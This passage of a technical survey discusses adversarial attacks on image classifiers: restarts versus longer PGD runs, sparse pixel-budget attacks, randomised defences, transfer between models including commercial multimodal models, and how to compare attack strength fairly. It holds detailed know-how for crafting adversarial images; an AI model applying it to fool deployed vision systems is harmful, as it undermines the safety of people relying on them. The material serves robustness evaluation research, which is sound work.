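The spread between runs doesn't determine how many more images further runs would break. If the attack had 20 uncertain images with a probability of 0.1 each, the mean would still be 42 and the standard deviation about 1.3, but five runs together would break 48 images instead of 47. A researcher who has already run several seeds can measure the gain directly, without running the attack again, by recording which images each run broke and pooling the successes.

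### More steps or more restarts

The gap between one run and many is often large. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports a hardened CIFAR-10 network with 57.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and reduced accuracy to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. Accuracy on a subset of that size can differ from accuracy on the full test set by about three points through chance alone. The restarts also used 1,000 times as much computation as the single run, and nobody tried one run of 100,000 steps. The result shows that a plateau in accuracy as steps increase can be misleading, but it doesn't show that restarts are the better use of a fixed amount of computation.

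In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) compared one 1,000-step run of PGD with ten 100-step runs on two hardened ResNet-18 networks.

| Dataset | 100 steps, one run | 1,000 steps, one run | 100 steps, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.92% | 53.87% | 53.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.28% | 31.24% | 31.11% |

Running plain PGD with more steps or more starting points made little difference. An ensemble of six attacks, with 100 steps each, reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 49.80%, about four percentage points lower than plain PGD achieved even with the extra computation. Changing the loss or the update rule was more effective than repeating the same attack.

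Another alternative to restarts is to randomise the step sizes. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws a separate step size for each feature at every step, uniformly between 0 and 2α. In the example with features A and B, this would stop B from alternating between the same two values. On Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%, and 20 steps with random sizes reduced it to 45.92%. PGD with 100 steps reduced it to 45.29%, and ten runs of 20 steps reduced it to 45.21%, a difference of 0.08 percentage points for twice the computation.

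Random step sizes made little difference on that network at 100 steps, where they reduced accuracy to 45.20%. They helped more on a hardened network for handwritten digits, where 100 steps with random sizes reduced accuracy to 91.68%, slightly below the 91.91% left by 500 steps of ordinary PGD.

A better search direction can also be worth more than several restarts. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, replaced the gradient in each sign step with

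sₜ = ∇L(xₜ) + βₜsₜ₋₁

where sₜ₋₁ is the previous direction and βₜ depends on how the gradient has just changed. They compared this attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), with Auto-PGD on 64 hardened models, using 100 steps per run. Both attacks started the first run at the centre of each feature's allowed range and the others at random points.

On 63 of the models, going from one run to five raised the error rate by 0.07 to 0.39 points under Auto-PGD and by 0.14 to 0.82 points under ACG. On the remaining model, the increases were 0.94 points under Auto-PGD and 2.37 points under ACG. A single run of ACG, with no random element, did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD on about three-quarters of the models.

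ACG seems to benefit from exploring more of the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring wrong class changed during the attack for 42% of images under ACG and 1.4% under Auto-PGD. Of the images that only ACG attacked successfully, 96% ended in a different wrong class from the one Auto-PGD had moved toward. Restarting Auto-PGD close to the original image may well lead it back to the same class.

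The type of perturbation limit also matters. Croce and Hein averaged FAB's results over six networks and five perturbation sizes. Increasing the runs from 10 to 100 lowered average robust accuracy by 0.7 points under L∞ limits, 0.8 under L2 limits and 3.8 under L1 limits. L1 limits favour changes to a few features, so restarts may be more valuable for sparse attacks. However, FAB isn't a sign attack, and its runs aren't independent, because each new starting point depends on the smallest successful change so far.

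More recent results are mixed. In 2025, Doldo and colleagues gained at most 0.34 points by restarting after a detected cycle. None of these experiments used a fixed mask, so they don't settle how an attacker confined to one region should divide the steps.

### Restarts with a pixel budget

The most direct evidence on sparse attacks comes from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026). Yan and Lau ran the earlier version of GRS on 13 combinations of CIFAR-10 network and pixel budget. They compared two runs of 10,000 steps with one run of 23,000, which gives the single run 15% more computation. The table shows robust accuracy for seven of these combinations, including all three in which the long run was stronger.

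| Network and budget | One run, 10,000 steps | Two runs, 10,000 steps each | One run, 23,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 5 | 5.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| L∞-hardened ResNet-18, 20 | 4.3% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| L∞-hardened WideResNet, 20 | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| L2-hardened ResNet-18, 20 | 6.3% | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| L2-hardened WideResNet, 20 | 8.5% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Sparse-PGD training, 20 | 34.2% | 32.4% | 32.1% |
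| Sparse-PGD training with TRADES, 20 | 58.0% | 55.8% | 55.3% |

Two runs were stronger than one longer run in nine of the 13 cases, weaker in three and tied in one. If the two options were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence at best that restarts are better than a longer run. Both options were clearly stronger than a single run of 10,000 steps.

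The gain from the second run was also much larger than the spread between seeds. The second run lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points, except on the ordinary network with ten pixels, where almost no images remained to break. The standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.55 points. The variance rule explains how the gain can be large while the spread is small. On the network trained with TRADES, a gain of 2.2 points is 44 of the 2,000 test images, which implies a standard deviation of √44, or 6.6 images (0.33 points).

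Some of what an ensemble gains from a new member might come simply from another random attempt. Adding all three members of sparse-AutoAttack to one run of GRS left lower accuracy than two runs of the earlier version in six cases, higher accuracy in six and the same in one, although the larger combination used up to 100,000 forward passes and the two runs used 60,000. Rerunning an existing member with the same amount of computation as a new one would show how much of the gain comes from the extra attempt.

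Restarts are not enough to make every attack strong. Yan and Lau split PGD-0's 10,000 steps into 100 runs of 100 steps, but on most networks it was still far weaker than a single run of projected Sparse-PGD.

### Classifiers that answer at random

Counting any success as a break makes sense only if the classifier always gives the same image the same label. Suppose a randomised classifier mislabels an image 2% of the time, whatever the attacker does. An attacker who makes ten runs and checks the label once at the end of each has an 18% chance of seeing at least one error. Checking after each of 100 steps in a single run raises the chance to 87%. Any such error would count as a success, although the attack did nothing to make it more likely.

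*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that a fixed set of adversarial examples has no clear meaning for a randomized classifier. The same image may fool it under one random draw and not under another, so success is a probability that depends on the image, the classifier and the noise.

Addepalli and colleagues encountered this problem with their own defence, which adds random noise to a network's internal activations and takes a majority vote over 100 draws. They drew one set of noise vectors in advance and used it for every attack in a series. The classifier's output then depended only on the image, so any additional break had to come from a different image. With the noise fixed, ten restarts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 54.61% to 54.57%.

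Repeated queries can also be a threat. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who needs one error and can keep submitting the same image. If the classifier is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, this falls to 37% after 100 attempts. If the noise is fixed, repetition doesn't help the attacker, because the same image always gets the same answer. An evaluation of this threat should state the number of queries and report the resulting accuracy separately from the results of any search for new adversarial images.

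Fixing the noise can also change the result of the attack. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator. DiffPure had 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise for every query, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with a single fixed pattern. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, since 67 of the 88 points remain when the noise is fixed.

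The missing 21 points have two possible explanations. The attacker may have tailored the images to one noise pattern, in which case many would fail against fresh noise. Or the changing noise may have disrupted the attack's gradients, so 88% was too high to begin with. Testing the successful images on many fresh draws would help distinguish the two. An attacker can also average the gradient over several draws before each step, although this made the attack no stronger against Addepalli and colleagues' defence.

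### Whether runs choose the same pixels

Two runs may fool the network on the same image by changing the same pixels or quite different ones. If the runs share most of their pixels, the network probably has a few weak spots in that image. If they share almost none, changing any of many small sets of pixels can fool the network, and protecting one set would help little.

A simple measure of overlap is the number of pixels that both runs changed, divided by the number that at least one of them changed. Two runs that each change 20 pixels and share five have an overlap of 5/35, or 0.14. The measured overlap needs to be compared with chance. In this example it is well above chance, because two random sets of 20 pixels from a CIFAR-10 image would share only 0.4 pixels on average.

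The final set may also contain pixels that contribute nothing to the attack, such as random initial pixels that remain by accident in GRS. Restoring pixels one at a time, and keeping each restoration if the network still misclassifies the image, would remove these before the comparison. It would also help to count neighbouring pixels as near matches, since two runs may change them to much the same effect. For PGD with a fixed mask, every run has nearly the same support, so it is more useful to measure how often two runs move a feature in the same direction.

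Zhong and colleagues measured the overlap between one-step Sparse-PGD and sparse-AutoAttack, which are different attacks rather than two runs of the same one. Yamamura and colleagues' Diversity Index measures how widely the images within a single run are scattered, rather than overlap. Yan and Lau report the accuracy under each seed but not the overlap between the seeds' pixels, so it is unclear whether their second run broke more images by finding new pixels or by finding better colours for similar ones.

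## How the number of steps affects transfer to other models

Extra steps usually raise the loss on the source model, whose gradients the attack follows, but they may make the image less effective against other models.

In the earlier example with two interacting features, changes a and b alter the source model's loss by b − 0.2a + 10ab, with ε = 0.1. Suppose the same changes alter the target model's loss by only b − 0.2a, because its features don't interact.

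| Attack on the source | Final (a, b) | Rise in source loss | Rise in target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Four steps of 0.05 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The longer attack reverses a to exploit an interaction that exists only in the source model. Researchers call this overfitting because it resembles a network learning details of its training images that don't carry over to new ones.

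### The momentum study of 2017

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used 1,000 ImageNet images to test how the number of steps affects transfer. They attacked Inception v3 with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, took between 1 and 10 steps, and tested the resulting images on three other networks. I-FGSM's success on those networks gradually fell as the number of steps rose.

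Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total v of past gradients and steps along its sign:

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(vₜ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives them all the same weight. The decay factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. Transfer was best near μ = 1, where they don't fade. If the first two normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.1), I-FGSM reverses the direction in which it moves the second feature at the second step. With μ = 1, the running total is (1.5, 0.3), so MI-FGSM keeps moving that feature in the original direction.

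The table shows success rates for images crafted on Inception v3, with ten steps for the iterated attacks.

| Tested on | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (source) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |

Dong and colleagues also used the other three networks as sources. I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in 10 of the 12 pairings, and MI-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in all 12.

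Momentum kept transfer high up to ten steps, but results were worse in a longer test. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked Inception v3 with 1 to 20 steps and tested the images on Inception v4. Transfer fell as the number of steps grew for I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and their own attack, which uses a version of the Adam optimiser. Their attack transferred best at every step count.

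However, an attack that optimises better on the source model doesn't always transfer better. In *Adapting Step-size*, Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023) built an attack that raised the source model's loss faster than MI-FGSM did. It did better than MI-FGSM in only six of 12 transfers between ordinary networks, and worse in all 12 transfers to adversarially trained ones.

### More steps or smaller steps

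Besides overfitting, a smaller total change to the input may explain the fall. Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T, so each step shrinks as the number of steps grows. With that setting, a feature reaches its limit only if every step moves it in the same direction, so several steps can produce a smaller total change than FGSM's single step. Yin and colleagues' Adam attack also divides a fixed total step length among its steps, though it has no sign function. Momentum makes steps reverse direction less often, and Dong and colleagues suggest that the resulting larger change may help MI-FGSM transfer.

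The size of the change could also explain why a random start reduced transfer in Yin and colleagues' tests. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, I-FGSM succeeded on 27.5% of images, but PGD, which adds a random start, succeeded on only 18.9%. If the steps add up to ε, a feature that always moves in one direction ends ε away from its original value when it starts there, but only 0.75ε away on average when it starts at a random point.

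In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) varied the step size and the step count separately. With a fixed step size, more steps improved I-FGSM's transfer from ResNet-50 until it levelled off. With a fixed number of steps, larger steps also improved transfer. They conclude that the small step size, rather than the number of steps, causes I-FGSM's poor transfer.

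Part of this improvement is expected because the early steps also make the change larger. With α = 1/255 and ε = 16/255, no feature can reach its limit before step 16. But with enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM, which already moves almost every feature to its limit. That advantage must come from a better combination of directions rather than a larger change.

Dong and colleagues also found a case where iteration helped. They attacked three networks at once by averaging the networks' logits, then tested the images on a fourth.

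| Network left out | FGSM | I-FGSM, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% |

This reversal supports the overfitting explanation, because a change that works on three networks can't depend as much on the peculiarities of one. Step size and overfitting probably both contribute to the fall in transfer. The fall isn't inevitable, because an attacker can keep the steps large or use several source models.

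### Interactions between parts of a perturbation

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a more precise account of overfitting. Two parts of a perturbation interact when their joint effect on the loss differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the two-feature example, the interaction is 10ab, which is −0.1 after one step and +0.1 after four. When there are more than two parts, the measure averages each pair's interaction over which of the other parts are present.

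If the loss is quadratic near the image, the interactions add up to δᵀHδ. Here H is the table of second derivatives, which record how fast each feature's slope changes as another feature moves. The eigenvectors of H are directions in which the loss curves independently, each with its own curvature λ. A single gradient step of size β multiplies the gradient's component along each of these directions by β. Many tiny steps whose sizes add up to β multiply it by

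(e^(βλ) − 1) / λ

With β = 1 and λ = 2, this factor is about 3.2 for repeated steps and 1 for a single step. In a direction with no curvature, both factors are 1. Repeated steps therefore favour the directions where the loss curves upwards most, and these directions contribute most to the interactions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that the interactions in the multi-step perturbation total at least as much as those in the single-step one. This holds whether the two attacks have the same total step size or produce changes of the same L2 length. The proof assumes a quadratic loss with no downward curvature and infinitely many infinitesimal steps. It also leaves out the sign function and clipping, so it applies only approximately to I-FGSM. Under similar simplifications, they also prove that momentum reduces the interactions.

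The link between interactions and transfer is less certain. Their argument assumes that different networks often have different runner-up classes for the same image. If so, an attack that pushes towards the source network's runner-up may fail on other networks, while one that mainly weakens the true class should transfer better. They prove that, under further assumptions, interactions in a single-step attack are smaller when the source network's scores for the rival classes are more even.

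They also tested the link between interactions and transfer on 50 ImageNet images and four networks, comparing perturbations of equal L2 length. Perturbations with larger interactions transferred much worse. Penalising interactions during the attack improved transfer. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, although the penalty may also have changed other properties of the perturbation.

Growing interactions can't fully explain the effect of step count. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that more steps improved transfer when the step size was fixed. Either the interactions didn't grow in those attacks, or the extra steps had benefits that outweighed them.

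### Targeted attacks often need hundreds of steps

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. In a 2017 contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team ran ten-step targeted attacks on single networks. The resulting images lowered the accuracy of other networks but almost never made them predict the chosen class.

Targeted attacks had transferred poorly partly because they were run for too few steps. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like images, with ε = 16 and a step size of 2 for every step count. To improve transfer, they used momentum, smoothed the gradient and randomly resized the image at each step. The table shows how often targeted attacks made on ResNet-50 succeeded on DenseNet-121 with three losses. Po+Trip is an earlier loss designed to stop the gradient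 from shrinking, and the logit loss raises the target class's logit.

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

After 20 steps the three losses look almost equally good, but after 300 they are up to 30 points apart. The ranking can also reverse with more steps. In an easier test with several source networks, Po+Trip scored higher than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% vs. 51.6%) but lower after 100 (84.4% vs. 87.7%).

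Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's advantage to its constant gradient. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the target class's logit is p − 1, where p is that class's probability, so it approaches zero as the attack succeeds on the source. For the logit loss, the slope is always −1. This explanation seems incomplete, because a sign step ignores the gradient's overall size and momentum normalises it. A shrinking gradient should matter on its own only if its values become too small for the computer to represent accurately. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the target class relative to the other classes that score highest on the source, and different classes may score highest on other networks.

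More steps don't help every targeted attack. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports success rates for targeted attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, using 10 to 400 steps. Plain I-FGSM and MI-FGSM each reached 0.1% after 400 steps. Random resizing raised this to 1.5%, and Admix, which blends other images into the input, raised it to 5.8%. Varying the input makes it harder for the attack to rely on details of the source model's response to one exact image.

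The paper's own method, RAP, looks for perturbations that still work when the image changes slightly. Adding RAP to Admix lowered the success rate from 1.4% to 0.6% at 10 steps but raised it from 5.8% to 17.1% at 400 steps, so a test at only 10 steps would have missed the benefit.

*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, ran targeted attacks for 100 steps instead of the usual 40, and most of them improved. The review recommends running attacks until the success rate levels off.

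### Evidence from current models

Ten steps remain a common setting for untargeted attacks on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), *TESSER* (2025) and *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) all compare attacks at ten steps with α = ε/T. Because these results cover only one step count, it remains unclear whether the 2017 pattern, in which transfer falls with more steps, holds for these architectures.

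*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) provides direct evidence on targeted attacks. It tested six commercial models that take both images and text, each on 100 pairs of source and target images.

| Steps | Mean success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5% |
| 300 | 85.5% |
| 400 | 82.5% |
| 500 | 84.5% |

Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 300 improved success on all six models. Success fell on all six at 400 steps, but the total loss was only 18 successes out of 600, and most of it was recovered at 500 steps. The curve therefore looks more like a plateau with some noise than a sustained fall.

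### When only some features may change

Dong, Yin, and Zhang, Benz and their colleagues all allowed changes to the whole image in their experiments. Ozbulak and colleagues transferred regional perturbations, but they used a single cap of 250 steps. None of these studies varied mask size and step count together, so the combined effect has to be estimated from theory.

If the gradient and the interactions are spread evenly over the image, a random mask covering a tenth of the features keeps a tenth of the first-order gain but only about a hundredth of the interactions, because both features in a pair must be inside the mask. At the same ε, a masked attack should therefore depend less on interactions, and extra steps should cause less of this overfitting.

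The advantage disappears if the attacker increases ε to compensate for the mask. Multiplying ε by ten restores the full first-order gain, but it also multiplies each interaction by 100, which returns their total to its unmasked level. The effect of curvature along individual features becomes ten times as large as without the mask, so differences in curvature between the two models could reduce transfer more. A compact region may also keep more than a hundredth of the total interaction, since neighbouring pixels probably interact more strongly than distant ones.

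With a pixel budget, an attack that keeps swapping pixels over extra steps may also settle on a set that works unusually well on the source model but poorly on others. A researcher could check for this by saving the image at several points in the run and testing each version on both the source and target models. If success kept rising on the source while it fell on the target, the later swaps would be overfitting to the source.

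## Comparing feature-restricted attacks fairly

A higher success rate shows that one attack is stronger than another only if both had the same task and the same resources. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, argue that papers introducing new attacks rarely meet this condition, because each uses its own networks, measures of success and amount of computation. Five things need to match:

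| Held equal | Error if it differs |
|---|---|
| Allowed changes | A looser limit looks like a stronger attack |
| Success criterion | An easier goal looks like a stronger attack |
| Test images | A difference between images looks like a difference between attacks |
| Computation | A longer run looks like a better method |
| Tuning | Well-chosen settings look like a better method |

### The same goal on the same images

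Success criteria can differ even within one study. In Reddy and Gujral's masking study, FGSM only had to halve the network's confidence, while PGD had to change the predicted class. Two studies that both define success as misclassification may still calculate success rates from different totals. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some papers require the network to classify the original image correctly and others do not.

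Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those 900. The attack's success rate is 67% of the correctly classified images, 60% of all images, or 70% of all images if the 100 that were already misclassified count as successes, as they do in AttackBench. Robust accuracy is safer to compare across studies because it is 30% under all three conventions.

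Different test images can make a weaker attack look stronger. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run two attacks from the AutoAttack package on 50 CIFAR-10 images, and a hardened network keeps 52.0% accuracy. The same network keeps 59.53% accuracy on the whole test set under the full AutoAttack, which is more thorough. With 50 images, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so chance alone can explain the gap.

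### What "k features" allows

Changing k pixels alters up to 3k channel values, and changing k channel values alters between k/3 and k pixels. A network's true robust accuracy under a budget of k pixels therefore lies between its true robust accuracy under budgets of 3k and k channel values.

In their sigma-zero experiments, Cinà and colleagues treated a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 separate values. With a budget of 24 values, their attack succeeded on 77.1% of images against one hardened network. An attacker allowed to change 24 pixels could do at least as well, because the same altered images change at most 24 pixels. The result does not show how well an attacker limited to eight pixels would do, even though eight pixels also contain 24 values.

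A fair comparison between a fixed-mask attack and an unmasked one also requires the same ε for both. If the masked attack gets a larger ε, each attack can make changes that the other can't, and the comparison measures whether larger changes to a smaller area are more effective than smaller changes to the whole image.

### One budget, the smallest change or a whole curve

Carlini and colleagues describe two common ways to define robustness. The first measures how much damage an attacker can do with a change of a fixed size. The second measures the smallest change that causes a misclassification, reported as a mean or median over images. Attacks with similar results on either measure can still differ greatly.

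On a CIFAR-10 network hardened against L2 attacks, Cinà and colleagues found that the FMN attack and one version of the Brendel-Bethge attack both needed to change a median of 33 values. When limited to 24 changes, they succeeded on 39.3% and 38.7% of images. But with no limit, FMN succeeded on every image and the other attack on only 58.6%, because it often failed to find a starting point. An attack that can change every value should always succeed, so failures without a limit usually mean that the attack is faulty.

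A curve of robust accuracy against budget shows such differences. An attack that minimises the size of the change gives the whole curve in one run, since each image counts as broken at every budget at or above the size found. If the attack has a fixed budget, each point needs a separate run. An image broken within a budget of 20 pixels also counts as broken at a budget of 50, so pooling the runs gives a curve that never rises as the budget grows.

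The best attack at one budget may not be the best at another. This table gives the robust accuracy that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 steps per attack.

| Network | Attack | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Projected Sparse-PGD | 23.9% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| | Sparse-RS | 20.0% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
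| Hardened ResNet-18 | Projected Sparse-PGD | 14.4% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| | Sparse-RS | 12.7% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| Hardened transformer | Projected Sparse-PGD | 48.0% | 30.5% | 15.9% |
| | Sparse-RS | 51.2% | 40.3% | 34.0% |

On four of the five networks tested, including the first two here, Sparse-RS was stronger at 20 pixels and Sparse-PGD was stronger at 100. On the transformer, Sparse-PGD was ahead throughout, and its lead grew from 3 points to 18. A study that tested only one of these budgets could have reached a different conclusion about which attack to use.

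### Why measures of distortion disagree

An attacker who changes fewer pixels usually has to change each of them more. Image-similarity scores treat this exchange differently from L0 or L∞. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels, is a rescaled L2 norm. For values between 0 and 1 it equals

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(‖δ‖₂² / n)

where n is the number of features, and a higher score means a closer match. The table applies it to four possible changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

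| Change to every channel of the chosen pixels | Pixels changed | L∞ | L2 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, whole image | 1,024 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 30.1 dB |
| 8/255, a tenth of the pixels | 102 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 40.1 dB |
| 80/255, a tenth of the pixels | 102 | 0.31 | 5.49 | 20.1 dB |
| Black to white, one pixel | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 30.1 dB |

Restricting FGSM to a tenth of the image raises the PSNR by 10 dB if ε stays the same, because fewer pixels change. This happens even if the attack no longer works. If the attacker multiplies ε by ten to make up for the lost area, the PSNR falls 10 dB below that of the unmasked attack. Testing whether masking makes an attack less visible therefore requires comparing masked and unmasked attacks with equal success rates.

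The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows and averages the results. The score depends on where the change falls. Adding random-signed noise of 8/255 to a flat window gives a score of about 0.48. Adding the same noise to a textured window, where the pixel values have a variance of 0.02, gives about 0.98, even though L0, L2, L∞ and PSNR are the same in both cases.

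SSIM can therefore rank an attack higher than the other measures do. In *XSPA*, the X-shaped mask had a better SSIM score than the mask of steepest pixels, although its average change was larger. None of these measures can establish whether a person would notice the changes, so a study that claims its changes are hard to see needs to test that with people.

### Counting computation

Step count is a poor measure of compute because some attacks need a gradient at every step and others do not. If a forward pass counts as one unit of compute and a backward pass as two, the attacks in sparse-AutoAttack use very different amounts at 10,000 steps each. The times come from Yan and Lau, who ran the attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks.

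| Attack | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image | Cost in units | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Sparse-PGD run | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 117–172 |
| Sparse-RS | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 277–423 |
| Full ensemble | up to 30,000 | up to 20,000 | up to 70,000 | 527–699 |

At equal step counts, Sparse-PGD uses three times the computation of Sparse-RS, yet Sparse-RS took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long. Sparse-RS makes no more passes through the network than Sparse-PGD, so the extra time probably comes from other work in its published code. The ensemble's times are for running all three members on every image.

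Counting a backward pass as two forward passes is debatable. In training, a backward pass computes gradients for both the parameters and the inputs of each layer, but an attack needs only the input gradients, so its backward pass can take less computation. Cinà and colleagues counted forward and backward passes equally, so they matched 1,000 steps of sigma-zero with 2,000 queries of Sparse-RS. With a weight of two for backward passes, Sparse-RS should have had 3,000 queries. Reporting forward and backward passes separately lets readers apply either weight.

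### Equal effort in tuning

Running every attack with its default settings may be unfair, because the defaults may suit one network and not another. Carlini and colleagues warn that existing attacks may fail against a new defence simply because they were tuned against existing ones. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each attack, on images not used in the final test.

Testing on images that were not used to choose the settings matters because the best of several settings will look good partly by luck. Yan and Lau chose the final version of GRS from nine variants using 500 ImageNet images and two networks. On those images, it beat the earlier version by 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points. On 1,000 new images, the gains were 2.3 and 2.8 points, so the average gain barely changed and luck seems to have played little part. However, apart from the number of PGD-0 restarts, the competing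 attacks used the settings from their own evaluation scripts, so they were not tuned in the same way.

### Testing a difference on paired images

When two attacks run on the same images, the images on which they agree cannot show which is stronger. The exact McNemar test uses only the others. On one CIFAR-10 network hardened against L∞ attacks, the results for GRS and sparse-AutoAttack on 2,000 images were:

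| | Sparse-AutoAttack fails | Sparse-AutoAttack succeeds or no attack is needed |
|---|---|---|
| GRS fails | 77 | 15 |
| GRS succeeds or no attack is needed | 49 | 1,859 |

GRS left 92 images unbroken (4.6%) and the ensemble 126 (6.3%). They disagreed on 64. If neither attack were better, each of these 64 images would be equally likely to fall to either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 49 to 15 in either direction:

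p = 2 × P(at most 15 heads in 64 tosses) ≈ 0.00002

This is strong evidence that GRS did better on this network. An unpaired test, which treats the two results as coming from separate sets of 2,000 images, would give a p-value of about 0.02 because it includes variation between images that pairing removes.

The test compares two particular runs, so it does not account for variation across random seeds. If no attack is better than any other, 20 such comparisons at the 5% level will still produce about one false positive on average. A small p-value also does not mean that a difference of 1.7 percentage points is large enough to matter.

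### When saving the image undoes the attack

Most image files store each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attack that works with fractional values may succeed in memory but fail once someone saves its output. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that rounding can push an image back across the boundary between two classes if the attack stopped just beyond it.

The effect of rounding also depends on the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding pixel values to whole numbers rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1 but cannot be ignored for their own attack, which makes much smaller changes. They therefore count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. When they need to restore an attack that rounding has weakened, they search nearby whole-number values.

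*DMS* (2024) compared several ways of converting attacked ImageNet images to whole numbers. The table shows how often Inception v3 still misclassified them.

| Attack | Round to nearest | Always round down | Round in the direction of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 86.19% | 90.87% | 100.00% |
| PGD | 96.07% | 96.07% | 100.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 24.59% | 82.00% | 96.32% |

The Carlini-Wagner results show how rounding can erase tiny changes. If the attack lowers a value from 100 to 99.8, rounding to the nearest whole number restores 100, while rounding down gives 99 and makes the change five times as large. Rounding along the gradient is designed to enlarge such changes, so a study that uses it must check the final image against ε again. The loss for I-FGSM is surprisingly large for a stated ε of 0.3, possibly because the attack stopped close to the class boundary.

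An FGSM step of exactly 8/255 moves one stored value to another, so it needs no rounding. Sparse-RS needs none either, because it sets every channel it changes to 0 or 1. GRS does the same for the pixels it adds, but its random starting colours can be fractional, and some may remain in the final image. Sigma-zero and Sparse-PGD also allow fractional values. Successes from GRS, sigma-zero and Sparse-PGD therefore need checking after conversion to stored values, as Antczak and colleagues did for every attack they compared.

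### What a gradient-free attack reveals

A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient and search at random, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best random search. If a gradient attack does worse than random search despite using more computation, it must be using the gradient badly, or the gradient must be misleading.

The network trained against Sparse-PGD with TRADES kept 80.3% accuracy under the two Sparse-PGD variants together, but only 61.4% under Sparse-RS, which used a sixth of the computation. The same variants did far better than Sparse-RS on a network hardened against L2 attacks, which suggests that the first network's gradients were the reason they did poorly on it.

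Small gaps between random search and gradient attacks are harder to interpret. On an L∞-hardened ResNet-18, the random search Sparse-RS left 7.2% accuracy and the two Sparse-PGD variants left 9.2%, even though the gradient does help to choose pixels on that model. A weak result from random search also doesn't rule out gradient masking, because the search may have run out of queries. When a gradient attack is confined to one region, the random search should use the same mask and ε.

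### AutoAttack, RobustBench and AttackBench

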